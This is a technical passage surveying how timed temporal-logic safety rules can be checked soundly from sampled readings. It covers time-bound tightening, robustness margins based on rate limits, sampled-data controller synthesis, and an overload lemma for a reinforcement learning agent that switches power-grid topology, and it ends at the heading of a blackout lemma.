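For an "always" rule, q must hold throughout a window whose position is uncertain by up to one period in either direction. The tightened rule therefore requires q at every reading from l − Δ to u + Δ after the reading with p. Since q cannot lapse between consecutive readings at which it holds, it holds throughout this longer window, which contains the required one wherever t lies.

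With reading 0 as the current one and reading 1 as the next, the table gives these translations:

| Rule, in minutes | Δ | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually within 10 | 5 | exactly reading 1 | readings 0 to 2 |
| eventually within 10 | 1 | readings 1 to 9 | readings 0 to 10 |
| always from 5 to 10 | 5 | readings 0 to 3 | readings 1 to 2 |
| always from 5 to 10 | 1 | readings 4 to 11 | readings 5 to 10 |
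| always from now to 10 | 5 | readings −1 to 3 | readings 0 to 2 |

For the overload rule with κ = 10 and Δ = 5, the first row forbids two overloaded readings in a row, which is the stricter check from the start of this subject. It can wrongly reject any overload of five to ten minutes. Shortening the period to Δ = 1 reduces these false alarms. The tightened rule then forbids ten overloaded readings in a row. Ten such readings mean that an unbroken overload lasted at least nine minutes, so the check can wrongly reject only overloads of nine to ten minutes.

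The last row includes the previous reading because a condition may begin almost a full sampling period before the reading that first shows it. If the rule is "whenever q holds, p holds for the next ten minutes", p must hold from the moment q begins.

Before the table can be used, the sampling period must divide every finite time bound in the rule, so a ten-minute bound allows periods of 5, 2 or 10/3 minutes but not 3. An engineer whose period is 3 minutes can shorten a ten-minute deadline to 9, which makes the rule stricter and therefore keeps the check sound. All negations must also be moved inward until they apply only to propositions. For example, the rule "if the pump runs throughout the next ten minutes, the tank is above its minimum at the end" has an "always" in its "if" part, but it is equivalent to "either the pump is off at some point in the next ten minutes, or the tank is above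 its minimum at the end". Moving the negation inward turns the "always" into an "eventually", whose interval has to shrink.

Furia and Rossi also prove that no method can give a stronger conclusion than theirs from the same readings if it changes only the formula's time bounds and works for every flat rule. Knowledge about a particular plant can still justify a less strict check.

### Rules with nested operators

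Furia and Rossi give a nested rule for which the theorem fails: at some time, p must hold continuously for one full sampling period, Δ. Suppose p means "overloaded", Δ is five minutes, and an overload lasts from minute 1 to minute 8. The behaviour satisfies the rule because the overload lasts more than five minutes. The loosened version checked at the readings requires two overloaded readings in a row, but only the reading at minute 5 falls within the overload. The readings therefore fail the check, so for this rule a failed check does not prove a violation.

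The problem is that the inner formula, "the overload continues for the next five minutes", is true only from minute 1 to minute 3. That interval is no longer than a sampling period, even though the overload itself lasts longer than one.

Operators without time limits do not cause this problem. Furia and Rossi show that the truth value of an LTL formula changes only when one of its propositions changes, so each value lasts at least as long as the propositions' minimum duration. A flat rule can therefore contain LTL formulas and remain closed under sampling. The same argument does not extend to closure under inverse sampling, which a safety guarantee needs.

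Another way to handle nesting is to replace the inner formula with a new proposition and require the two to be always equivalent. This works for MTL in general but can fail for slow behaviours, because the new proposition must also be slow. Suppose the inner formula is "p is switching from false to true at this instant". It is true only at isolated instants, so a proposition equivalent to it breaks the minimum-duration condition. No slow behaviour then satisfies the rewritten formula, even though many satisfy the original.

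### A procedure with three answers

The two translations also give a way to verify a model when MTL rules describe both the system and the property it should have. The procedure runs up to two tests in discrete time:

- *The proof test* asks whether all readings allowed by the loosened system rules satisfy the tightened property. The loosened rules allow the readings of every slow run of the system, so a "yes" proves the property for all slow runs.
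- *The refutation test* asks whether all readings allowed by the tightened system rules satisfy the loosened property. If some do not, every slow behaviour with those readings is a genuine run of the system and breaks the property.

The result is inconclusive if the proof test fails and the refutation test finds no counterexample.

Furia and Rossi proved in other work that MTL is decidable over slow behaviours for any fixed Δ, with the same worst-case complexity as in discrete time. An algorithm that always reaches a verdict therefore exists in theory, but it relies on decision procedures for unusual logics, and nobody had implemented those procedures at the time. Furia and Rossi preferred an incomplete method that could use existing discrete-time tools.

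The earlier example, in which p switches from false to true once and stays true, shows how an inconclusive result arises. The property is "if p holds now, it holds exactly one time unit from now", or p → **F**_[1,1] p when written with "eventually". The sampling period is 1/k for some whole number k. Tightening turns the interval into readings k + 1 to k − 1. That range is empty, so the tightened property reduces to "p never holds", and the proof test fails.

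The refutation test doesn't help either. Tightening the system rule "once p holds, it always holds" adds a reading at the start, so if p holds at one reading, it must also hold at the reading before, and so on back through the whole sequence. This contradicts the requirement that p is false at some time. No sequence of readings satisfies the tightened system rules, so the test has no candidate counterexamples. The outcome is the same for every k.

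"Eventually" and "always" mean the same thing when the interval is a single instant, so the property can also be written p → **G**_[1,1] p. Its tightened version requires p at readings k − 1 to k + 1, which this system satisfies, so the proof test now succeeds. Furia and Rossi also rewrite the system rule as "once p holds, it holds from Δ later onwards". This is equivalent to the original for slow behaviours, but its tightened version starts at the current reading instead of an earlier one, so there are once again readings for the refutation test to check.

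Shortening the sampling period may not help, and its effect can be hard to predict. Furia and colleagues use the rule "if p holds, q holds between 1 and 2 time units later". When the sampling period Δ is 1/k, the tightened version of this rule requires q to hold at least once from k + 1 to 2k − 1 readings after p. They interpret one fixed sequence, with p at reading 0 and q at readings 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, using different values of Δ. The sequence fails the tightened rule exactly when k is a power of two, so the result keeps switching between pass and fail as the period shrinks.

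### Experiments with Zot

Furia and colleagues built the procedure into Zot, a tool that translates discrete-time MTL into a logical satisfiability problem and passes it to a standard solver. Zot searches for counterexamples among runs up to a chosen length, including infinite runs that repeat within that length. They tried the procedure on two small models using a desktop computer with 2 gigabytes of memory.

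One model is a liquid reservoir that may leak and has a pump to refill it. The pump runs whenever the level is below a control threshold, which is higher than the permitted minimum. The model relates the level at one moment to the level ten time units later, and guarantees that it will then be above the minimum in three cases:

- The level is above the threshold now.
- The level is above the minimum now, and the pump runs throughout the ten units.
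- The level is above the minimum now, and the reservoir neither fills nor leaks throughout the ten units.

The property is that once the level is above the threshold, it stays above the minimum from ten units later onwards. (The 2008 paper has the level above the minimum immediately after that moment, a stronger version that the same authors had ruled out for this model in 2007.)

The other model is a coffee machine with various delays. Its two properties are that pouring ends only if someone inserted a key within a certain earlier period, and that a cup is present during pouring. Furia and colleagues report these results, with a search length of 200 steps for the reservoir and 50 for the coffee machine:

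| Model | Property | Δ | Result | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | level | 10 | confirmed | 33.3 s | 61 MB |
| Reservoir | level | 10/3 | refuted | 108.6 s | 1,240 MB |
| Coffee machine, short delays | key | 1 | confirmed | 27.7 s | 56 MB |
| Coffee machine, short delays | cup | 1 | confirmed | 19.4 s | 47 MB |
| Coffee machine, long delays | key | 1 | confirmed | 60.8 s | 83 MB |
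| Coffee machine, long delays | cup | 1 | inconclusive | 71.8 s | 272 MB |

The reservoir property is confirmed at Δ = 10 but refuted with more frequent readings, at Δ = 10/3, because the procedure uses Δ both as the time between readings and as the shortest time for which the plant's conditions must last. At Δ = 10, one of the three cases applies at every moment. At Δ = 10/3, the pump may switch off partway through a ten-unit interval, and then it is possible that none of the cases applies. The model then guarantees nothing about the level ten units later, so it permits runs in which the reservoir drops below its minimum. Both verdicts are correct for the behaviours they cover. An engineer who samples every 10/3 units but knows that the pump never switches so soon would have to add that fact to the model.

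A confirmation also depends on the search length. For the reservoir, a separate test showed that ten steps were enough to cover all cases. For the coffee machine, this test often showed that the search length was too short, and in larger cases Furia and colleagues stopped it unfinished after 24 hours. With short delays and Δ = 1/3, Zot confirmed the cup property at a search length of 10 but refuted it at 20.

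The coffee machine model also needed changes before the method could handle it, because it contained instantaneous events, such as the start of pouring, which the minimum-duration condition excludes. Furia and colleagues replaced each one with a condition that holds for a short time before the event. For example, "pouring starts" became "the machine is not pouring now but will be ν time units from now".

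In *Practical Automated Partial Verification of Multi-Paradigm Real-Time Models*, Furia, Pradella and Rossi extended the method to systems that combine timed automata with MTL rules. They express the automaton's possible runs as MTL rules and then apply the same two translations. When they worded those rules in the most direct way, the translated versions were too coarse to be useful, and a discrete-time run could both make and not make a transition. They got better results when they described a change from state A to state B as "A now, and B exactly one sampling period later".

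The test case is a server that makes up to two attempts to complete a client's request. One property is that every run of the protocol ends within a time limit. With Δ = 1, the result was inconclusive for a limit of 18 time units, but the tool confirmed the property for a limit of 19 in about five minutes. Tightening removes one period from the end of an "eventually" interval, and the extra unit makes up for it. An engineer who needs a proof for a limit of 18 would have to design the protocol to finish within 17.

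Running time grew quickly with the length of the protocol. The same property took about five and a half hours with a limit of 90 units, extended to 91 for the proof, and a search length of 105 steps. The tool spent most of that time converting formulas into the solver's input format, a step that Furia and colleagues expected they could speed up.

### Alternatives to the two-sided condition

Digitisation needs a complete log but no minimum-duration condition. The two theories also suit different rules. Furia and Rossi show that some are sampling invariant without being closed under digitisation in both directions, and that others are the reverse.

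One example is the rule "if p holds, q follows in less than h time units". The rule is flat, so it is sampling invariant, but rounding can break it. With h = 2, a response after 1.5 units satisfies the rule, but rounding up moves the response to exactly 2. An engineer can still check the rule by digitisation, because that requires only closure under inverse digitisation, which the rule has. The example for the reverse case is more artificial. It combines the nested rule above with a condition that no event log can satisfy, so there are no traces for rounding to affect.

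For the heart rule, both theories lead to the same check. The rule is flat, so the table applies directly. With a one-millisecond period, the check requires an activation at one of the readings from 181 to 239, the same range as in Pandya's repair for digitisation. Sampling has the practical advantage that an engineer can see from the formula whether a rule is flat, while closure under inverse digitisation is undecidable in general.

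According to Furia and Rossi, Van Hung and Giang replaced the two-sided minimum-duration condition with a one-sided one in their work on duration calculus, a logic for reasoning about the total time for which conditions hold. Their δ-stability condition requires a proposition that becomes true to stay true for more than δ, but sets no minimum on how long it stays false.

Many safety rules need only a one-sided condition, such as the earlier assumption for the blackout rule that blackouts last longer than Δ. That assumption allows two blackouts to be only seconds apart. In the three-step argument for "whenever p holds, q holds between l and u later", only p has to last, because the argument needs just one reading at which q holds, however long q continues. For an "always" rule, p must last and so must any interruption of q, because a short interruption could fall between two readings.

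The overload rule with κ = 10 and Δ = 5 needs neither kind of condition, because the readings can miss only overloads that the rule allows. The full two-sided condition makes it possible for one theorem to cover all flat rules in both directions, but an engineer working with a particular rule may have to establish much less.

De Alfaro and Manna's method does not limit the plant's speed in advance. Furia and colleagues explain that it divides a run into finer and finer intervals until every part of the formula has a constant truth value within each interval. A formula has *finite variability* if such a division exists for every run. For these formulas, a discrete-time proof also holds in continuous time, but some properties that hold in continuous time have no such discrete-time proof. The method suits a mathematical model, where an engineer can divide a run as finely as necessary, but not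 a policy with a fixed sampling period.

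## Proofs that limit how fast the physical state can change

The minimum-duration condition concerns true/false propositions such as "overloaded", but a controller usually reads numbers. Loads of 70% and 99% of a line's limit both count as "clear", although 99% is much closer to an overload. If engineers know how fast a quantity can change, they can tell from its distance to the limit at each reading whether it could have crossed the limit between readings. In the late 2000s, Fainekos and Pappas developed this idea into a theorem that covers MTL rules with nested operators.

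### The margin for a single limit

Let x(t) be the load of a line as a percentage of its limit, and suppose the load changes by at most L percentage points per minute. Take two consecutive readings x_k and x_{k+1}, made Δ minutes apart at times t_k and t_{k+1}, and any time t between them. The load can have risen by at most L(t − t_k) since the earlier reading, and it can fall by at most L(t_{k+1} − t) before the later one:

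x(t) ≤ x_k + L(t − t_k)

x(t) ≤ x_{k+1} + L(t_{k+1} − t)

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by two gives

x(t) ≤ (x_k + x_{k+1})/2 + LΔ/2.

If both readings are at least LΔ/2 below the limit, the load cannot exceed the limit between them. With a limit of 100%, L = 1 percentage point per minute and Δ = 5 minutes, the margin is 2.5 percentage points, so two neighbouring readings of 97.5% or less are enough. A smaller margin would not guarantee this, because a load of 97.5% could climb to exactly 100% in 2.5 minutes and return to 97.5% by the next reading. The highest possible load between readings depends only on their average, so readings of 96% and 98% are also safe, with a peak of at most 99.5%.

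A shield must decide before the next reading arrives, so it can use only the first inequality. The load could rise for the whole sampling period, which doubles the margin to LΔ, or 5 points, so the last reading must be 95% or less.

This argument holds for an overload of any duration, even one second, as long as the load approaches the limit gradually.

### A margin for a whole rule

Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, first published the theorem, and Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, extended it. They treat each proposition as a region of possible states. Its value at a reading is the distance from the state to the edge of the region, positive inside and negative outside. For example, "the load is below 100%" has the value 6 at a load of 94% and −3 at 103%. The values then combine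 as follows:

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| not p | minus the value of p |
| p and q | the smaller of the two values |
| p or q | the larger of the two values |
| **F**_I p | the largest value of p at any reading within I |
| **G**_I p | the smallest value of p at any reading within I |
| p **U**_I q | for each reading within I, the smallest of q's value there and p's values before it; then the largest of these results |

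The value of the whole rule is its *robustness margin*, which Fainekos and Pappas call the robustness estimate. A signal satisfies the rule if its margin is positive and breaks it if its margin is negative. If a continuous signal has margin ε > 0, every other signal that always stays less than ε away from it also satisfies the rule. One of their examples is the rule "if the signal drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". Two signals satisfy this rule, but one does so by such a small margin that a little added noise makes it fail.

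*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) states a related result for signal temporal logic. If every numerical expression in the rule is Lipschitz continuous, so is the margin, so the margin changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the signal.

### The theorem

Let E(d) be a bound on how far the state can move in a time d. A rate limit gives E(d) = Ld, but Fainekos and Pappas allow any function that never decreases. The readings may be unevenly spaced, in which case Δ is the longest gap between them. The check has three steps:

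1. Move negations inward and tighten the time bounds by Δ at each end, as in Furia and Rossi's method.
2. Compute the margin of this tightened rule from the readings.
3. If the margin is greater than E(Δ), the original rule holds in continuous time.

What is new is the numerical margin, which replaces Furia and Rossi's minimum-duration condition.

The proof works upwards from the propositions. If a proposition's value at a reading exceeds E(Δ), the state stays in the region, and the proposition stays true, for at least Δ before and after that reading. If this holds at consecutive readings, the proposition is true at every instant between them. The adjusted time bounds allow for the difference of up to Δ between an arbitrary instant and a nearby reading. Because the same reasoning applies at each level of the formula, the theorem also covers nested rules, for which Furia and Rossi's theorem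 can fail.

The sampling period Δ must be less than a third of the shortest interval in the rule. An "eventually" interval of width w shrinks to w − 2Δ, which must still be longer than Δ to guarantee that it contains a reading. This excludes rules about a single instant, such as "exactly ten minutes from now".

A finite record must also be long enough for the rule. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of checking the rule "p holds from 2.2 to 4.2 time units from now" on a signal that ends at 2.4 and has readings every 0.5 units up to 2. No reading falls within the interval, so the check would pass by default, even if p is false from 2.2 to 2.4.

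They apply the theorem to three signals, and the margin is large enough each time:

| Signal | Rule | Δ | Margin | E(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin t + sin 2t | up to time 9π/2, whenever the signal is at least 1.5, it is at most −1 at some point between π and 2π later | 0.2 | 0.7428 | 0.6 |
| the same with noise of up to 0.1 | the signal stays between −4 and 4 until time 4π, and is at most 0 at some point from 3π to 4π | 0.5 | 1.7372 | 1.7 |
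| output of a feedback system | at some point from 6 to 8 seconds, the output begins a ten-second stretch between −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.045 s | 0.2372 | 0.2182 |

The slope of sin t + sin 2t never exceeds 3, so E(0.2) = 0.6. Noise can add another 0.2 to the difference between two values, and shortening the sampling period does not reduce this part of the bound.

For the feedback system, the margin cannot exceed 0.25, because no point in the permitted band is further than that from the band's edge. The output can change by about 4.85 per second, so the sampling period must be shorter than about 0.052 seconds. The rule's time bounds alone would allow periods of up to 0.67 seconds.

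If the margin is too small, the theorem gives no conclusion. Fainekos and Pappas suggest shortening the sampling period or using a monitor that adjusts the period to the current margin.

They also prove a two-sided version for evenly spaced readings whose period divides every time bound in the rule. This version keeps the rule the same except for a small change to "until". The continuous-time margin differs from the margin at the readings by at most E(Δ), so a margin below −E(Δ) at the readings proves a violation. For the feedback system with Δ = 0.01 seconds, the margin at the readings is 0.2379 and E(Δ) is 0.0485, so the continuous-time margin is between 0.1894 and 0.2864.

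Neither version helps check the overload rule. With κ = 10, Δ = 5 and L = 1, the two-sided version requires a load below 95% in every three consecutive readings. But the readings on either side of an overloaded one must be at least 95%, since the load can change by only 5 points in five minutes. The check therefore fails any run with an overloaded reading in the middle, even if the overload lasted only one minute. The earlier check, which forbids two overloaded readings in a row, is less strict and needs no rate limit. Rate limits are more useful for a rule such as "the load never exceeds 100%", because true/false readings can miss a violation completely.

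### Where the rate limit comes from

L limits how fast the state changes over time, whereas the Lipschitz condition in Yun and colleagues' work concerns the plant's equations. An engineer may get L from a model of the plant or estimate it from data.

The feedback system shows how to derive L from a model. Its state x has two components and follows the equation

dx/dt = Ax − b·sat(cx),

where A is a matrix, b and c are vectors, and sat clips the controller's output to between −1 and 1. Fainekos and Pappas use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases along a run, to show that the state stays within about 1.17 of the origin. From there the calculation is short:

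- The term Ax contributes at most 1.17 to the speed of the state, and the clipped action contributes at most 1, for a total of 2.17.
- The output is twice one component plus the other, so it changes at most √5 times as fast as the state, or about 4.85 per second.

The Lyapunov function depends on this controller, and finding one for a neural network policy may be difficult. *Closing the Gap between Discrete Abstractions and Continuous Control* (Liu, 2021) instead bounds the state's speed by M, the highest speed that the plant's equations allow for any state and action in given bounded sets. This bound applies to any policy, as long as the actions and the state stay within those sets. It is looser because it includes actions that the policy would never choose. Once the policy has acted, an engineer can tighten the bound for the current sampling period by considering only the action that the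 controller is holding.

Fainekos and Pappas also mention a general way to derive L from a differential equation over a limited time, but they consider the result too conservative for practical use, except as a local bound for one sampling period at a time.

When no model is available, optimisation methods can estimate L from recorded values. These estimates tend to be too low because the slope between two readings is only the average rate of change. If the load rises by two points and falls back between readings, the measured slope is zero. If an engineer uses L = 1 when the true value is 1.4, two readings of 97.5% at Δ = 5 pass the check, although the load could have reached 101% between them. The mathematics remains valid, but the guarantee depends on an empirical assumption about L. More frequent measurements can make the estimate more reliable, and a safety factor makes the check more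 cautious, but neither proves that L is high enough.

Simulated signals also have gaps between their time steps. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) presents a method for planning trajectories that satisfy timed rules. Despite the title, the method evaluates "always" only at points on a dense time grid, and its guarantee applies to this numerical trajectory, up to the accuracy of the integration. An engineer could add a margin based on the rate limit to cover the instants between grid points. Fainekos and Pappas assume that their simulation of the feedback system is exact, and the 2007 paper leaves including simulation error in E to future work.

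### Jumps

Roop and colleagues criticise Fainekos and Pappas's method for its strong assumptions about the smoothness of signals. Switching in a power grid breaks those assumptions. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 60% of their limit, and one switches out. In a simplified model, the other line takes over the whole flow and its load jumps instantly to 120%, so no finite L can bound how fast the load changes.

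The function E could include the jump, for example as E(d) = 60 + Ld. But with Δ = 5 and L = 1, the margin would be 65 points, and the line would pass only if every reading were below 35%.

A *hybrid model* has several modes, each with its own differential equation, and transitions between modes that may change the state instantly. Fainekos and Pappas suggest using the largest bound E of any mode. This works if the modes differ only in how fast the state moves, but not if the state jumps during a transition. In that case the engineer has to split the run at each jump and apply the rate limit to each piece.

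For example, suppose the load on the remaining line is measured at 60% at minute 5 and 90% at minute 10, and the other line switched out at minute 7. With L = 1, the load was at most 62% before the switch and, counting back from the later reading, at most 93% after it. If the engineer knows only that a single switch occurred between the readings, the load was at most 95%. But if the other line could have switched out and back in, both readings might be 60% while the load was 120% in between. The engineer cannot rule this out from the readings alone and needs a record of every switching event.

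A policy that changes the grid's topology also causes jumps in load when it acts. The latest reading describes the old topology, so it does not bound the load after the action. A shield should therefore start from the load that a power-flow calculation predicts for the new topology and add the margin LΔ.

### Bracketing the times of events

A rate limit can also show when a quantity crossed its limit. *MITL Verification Under Timing Uncertainty* (Selvaratnam, Cantoni and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that uses such information and doesn't need high-frequency sampling. For each proposition, the algorithm needs a set of intervals in which the proposition certainly holds and a second set that covers every time at which it could hold. It combines these step by step into the corresponding two sets for the whole rule. The gap between the two sets measures how conservative the result is.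 If the two sets are identical for every proposition, the verification is exact.

This approach can distinguish the 7-minute and 14-minute overloads from the start of this subject, which gave identical readings of "clear" and "overloaded". Suppose the readings are numbers and L = 1:

| True overload | Load at minutes 0, 5, 10 and 15 | Certainly overloaded | Possibly overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
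| minute 4 to 11 | 97, 101, 101, 97 | minute 4 to 6 and 9 to 11 | minute 3 to 12 |
| minute 0.5 to 14.5 | 99.5, 104, 104, 99.5 | minute 1 to 14 | minute 0.5 to 14.5 |

A load of 97% takes at least three minutes to reach 100%, and a load of 101% stays above 100% for at least a minute before and after the reading. The shorter overload therefore lasted at most nine minutes, which proves that the run satisfies the overload rule with κ = 10. The longer overload lasted at least 13 minutes, which proves a violation.

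The algorithm reaches the first result by combining intervals. The line is certainly clear from minute 12, so "the line is clear at some point within ten minutes" is certainly true from minute 2. The line is also certainly clear until minute 3, so the statement is true throughout the record. The margin theorem cannot be used to prove this, because it applies the same allowance E(Δ) around every reading and does not account for how the values of neighbouring readings limit each other.

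Exact results are possible when a formula describes the whole trajectory. In *Sampling Polynomial Trajectories for LTL Verification*, Selvaratnam, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) consider piecewise polynomial trajectories and regions defined by polynomials. They choose sampling times that capture every move from one region to another, so the sampled sequence satisfies an LTL rule without the "next" operator exactly when the continuous trajectory does. This method suits trajectories planned by a computer, but not measured signals, which come without such a formula.

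*Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) handles uncertain models by computing, for each time, a set that contains every state the system could be in. When this set lies partly inside and partly outside a region, the method cannot determine whether the system is in that region. It marks these periods and carries the marks through the formula, so an undetermined verdict can be traced back to its source.

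Fainekos and Pappas's margin covers only errors in the signal's value. Event logs need a different kind of margin because their uncertainty is in the timestamps, and a small shift in one timestamp can change the verdict. Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026) define a robustness measure for these timing errors.

### Constructing a controller with a margin

The results so far are about how a plant behaves under an existing controller. Liu asks when an algorithm can construct a controller that reads the plant at fixed intervals and still satisfies a rule in continuous time. The rules are LTL formulas without "next", so they have no time limits, but they apply to every instant of the trajectory.

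Liu shrinks the region of each proposition by ε, so that a proposition counts as true only if it holds everywhere within ε of the current state. If the readings satisfy the rule with these smaller regions, the continuous trajectory satisfies the original rule, provided that

ε ≥ (M + δ)Δ/2.

Here M is the plant's highest speed and δ limits how much an unknown disturbance can add to it. As in the single-limit case, every instant is within Δ/2 of some reading, so it is enough to account for half a sampling period of motion. Liu's definition of a controller includes trained policies because it allows any function from past readings to the next action.

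Liu reduces the margin by dividing each of the controller's sampling periods into shorter steps and using the model to calculate the state at each step, while the action stays the same. If a policy acts every five minutes and the model uses half-minute steps, a speed limit of 1 point per minute gives a margin of 0.25 points instead of 2.5. This requires a reliable model of the plant, because the policy still takes no readings between its decisions.

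The main theorem assumes that the states and actions lie in bounded, closed sets, and that small changes in either have a limited effect on the plant's equations. For a given rule and sampling period, a shrinkage ε > 0 and two disturbance limits δ₁ < δ₂, a procedure always establishes one of the following:

- A controller with this period can satisfy the original rule under disturbances of up to δ₁. In this case the procedure also constructs one.
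- No controller with this period can satisfy the rule with regions shrunk by ε under disturbances of up to δ₂.

Liu calls this *robust decidability*. Both statements can be true, for example when a controller can satisfy the rule only with very little room for error. The procedure may then report that no sufficiently robust controller exists.

To prove the theorem, Liu replaces the plant with a finite model whose states are the cells of a grid. The model includes everything the plant can do under disturbances of up to δ₁, but nothing that would require disturbances larger than δ₂. The cells have to shrink faster than the time step, because an error of η in position over a step of length τ has the same effect as a disturbance of size η/τ in speed. A cell width of τ² works, for example. For a plant with two state variables, halving the time step then multiplies the number of cells by 16. Liu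 presents the result as theoretical and hopes it will encourage work on computing finite models that match the plant closely.

Shrinking the regions can make a rule impossible to satisfy. In one of Liu's examples, x must stay between −1 and 0 until it is between 0 and 1. A trajectory that starts below zero can satisfy this by passing through zero. Any shrinkage leaves a gap between the two regions, and no continuous trajectory can cross it without breaking the rule.

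Liu also gives conditions that guarantee a robust controller exists. Suppose some trajectory satisfies the rule with shrunken regions, and the plant is controllable around it, meaning that actions can steer the state between any two nearby points without leaving the neighbourhood. Then some sampled-data controller satisfies the original rule even under small disturbances.

*Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, 2019) left open whether a procedure could also cover controllers with arbitrarily short sampling periods. The 2021 paper shows that no general procedure can. Even the simple plant dx/dt = u, where the controller sets the speed u directly, can imitate any computer program. Each state of the program corresponds to a number between 0 and 1, and the controller moves x from one number to the next. The numbers get closer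 together near zero, so the controller needs shorter and shorter sampling periods to reach them exactly. A procedure that could decide whether x ever reaches a given number could also decide whether any program eventually stops, and no procedure can do that. Robust decidability holds again if the sampling period has any positive lower limit, such as one set by a sensor's maximum rate.

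## A reinforcement learning agent on a test grid: two proofs and a statistical test

When a controller switches power lines in and out of service, the loads on the lines can jump, so a bound on how fast loads change is of little help. Cheng and colleagues use only true/false readings, so jumps do not affect their method. In a short paper for a 2023 symposium on dependable computing, they tighten two safety rules for a power grid into LTL formulas about the readings and sketch proofs that each formula implies the original rule. They then estimate how often a reinforcement learning agent satisfies the tightened overload rule.

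### The agent and the ten-minute limit

Changing a grid's topology can relieve an overloaded line at little cost. But operators cannot simulate hundreds of possible changes in real time, so most instead disconnect customers or pay power stations to change their output. According to Cheng and colleagues, stabilising the German network cost more than 1.4 billion euros in 2017. Companies such as the French transmission operator RTE are therefore investigating whether reinforcement learning can find useful topology changes.

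In the study's model, time is continuous, and the grid behaves differently under each topology. The agent acts every Δ = 5 minutes, and the rule allows overloads of at most κ = 10 minutes.

Cheng and colleagues describe this limit as "regulated", but they cite the design of a competition, Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a retrospective on the 2020 edition, explains that an agent has to keep a simulated grid supplied, and that a line disconnects automatically if it stays overloaded too long. According to *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), a line above 150% of its rating disconnects at once. For a smaller overload, the agent has ten minutes, or two time steps, to relieve the line before it disconnects. In both cases the line is out of service for 50 minutes. The overload rule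 includes only the ten-minute limit, so it applies the same limit at 101% and 160%.

*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) explains that the 14-node test grid came without thermal limits, so the competition's designers chose limits that would produce some overloads, many of which a simple baseline agent could resolve. An agent's success rate on such a grid therefore depends partly on how difficult the designers made the task.

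### The overload lemma

Let N be the whole number of sampling periods that fit in κ, and let **X**^j stand for j "next" operators in a row. The tightened overload rule is

**G**(oload → ¬oload ∨ **X** ¬oload ∨ … ∨ **X**^(N−1) ¬oload).

The first option, ¬oload, contradicts oload, so it can never apply. The rule therefore requires at least one clear reading among any N consecutive readings. With κ = 10 and Δ = 5, N is 2, so a clear reading must follow every overloaded one.

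The lemma states that if the readings satisfy this formula, the original rule **G**(oload → **F**_[0,κ] ¬oload) holds in continuous time. The proof shows that a run that breaks the original rule also breaks the tightened one:

1. If a run breaks the original rule, there is a time t from which the line is overloaded at every instant up to and including t + κ.
2. The first reading at or after t comes less than Δ after t, the second less than 2Δ after t, and the Nth less than NΔ after t. Since NΔ is at most κ, all N readings fall within the overload.
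3. These N consecutive readings all show an overload, which the tightened rule forbids.

The proof makes no assumption about how long overloads or the gaps between them last, how fast the load changes, or how the agent chooses its actions. The readings don't have to be evenly spaced, as long as consecutive readings are no more than Δ apart. A late reading can let a longer overload pass the check. If readings come at minutes 0, 5, 11 and 16, an overload from just after minute 5 to just before minute 16 appears only at minute 11, so it passes despite lasting almost 11 minutes.

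The formula agrees with the tightening table from Furia and Rossi's theory, where "eventually within κ" becomes "at one of readings 1 to N − 1" when Δ divides κ.

Any looser limit on consecutive overloaded readings would be unsound. A check that allowed N overloaded readings in a row could pass an overload of any length below (N + 1)Δ, which is greater than κ because only N whole periods fit in κ. With κ = 10 and Δ = 5, it could pass an overload of almost 15 minutes.

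### False alarms

The check never rejects a single overload of up to (N − 1)Δ and always rejects one of NΔ or more. Between these lengths, whether it rejects the overload depends on when the overload starts. With Δ = 5 minutes, a seven-minute overload covers two readings if it starts in the last two minutes before a reading, and one otherwise. If the start is random, the check rejects this permitted overload 40% of the time.

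For κ = 10, the same calculation gives these results for other sampling periods:

| Δ (minutes) | N | Never rejects overloads up to | Always rejects overloads from | Chance of rejecting a 7-minute overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | (may reject any overload) | 6 min | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 5 min | 10 min | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 min | 8 min | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 min | 9 min | 33% |
| 2 | 5 | 8 min | 10 min | 0% |
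| 1 | 10 | 9 min | 10 min | 0% |

Reading more often can make the check stricter. When Δ falls from 5 to 4 minutes, N is still 2, but two readings now cover less time, so the check rejects every overload of 8 minutes or more. A less strict check would be unsound, because two overloaded readings could come from an overload of almost 12 minutes. Sampling periods that divide κ exactly avoid this problem.

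The table assumes that each overload is isolated. Several short overloads can also cause a false alarm if each coincides with a reading. At Δ = 5 this takes two overloads, and at Δ = 1 it takes ten in a row.

The 40% figure also assumes that the readings do not affect when the overload ends, which is wrong if the agent ends it. Suppose an overload begins at minute 3. The agent detects it at minute 5 and acts, but the action is not enough. At minute 10 the agent detects the overload again, and its second action clears the line. The overload lasted seven minutes, which the original rule allows, but it appeared in two consecutive readings. The check therefore rejects every overload that the agent needs two actions to clear, whenever it started.

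At Δ = 5, the tightened rule therefore requires every overload the agent sees to be over by its next reading. The competition allows two steps, so an agent trained under the competition's rules may use both, and would then fail the tightened rule even when it keeps to the ten-minute limit. A separate monitor that reads the line every minute would remove most of these false alarms without changing the agent, because the proof does not require the readings to coincide with the agent's decisions.

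The overload rule limits only unbroken overloads, and even a perfect check would not change that. A line that is clear for the first minute of every ten and overloaded for the other nine satisfies the original rule, although it is overloaded 90% of the time. If the readings at minutes 0, 10 and 20 fall in the clear minutes, the line also satisfies the tightened rule. Cheng and colleagues want the rule to prevent overheating, but a line that cools for only one minute in ten may keep getting hotter.

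### The blackout lemma

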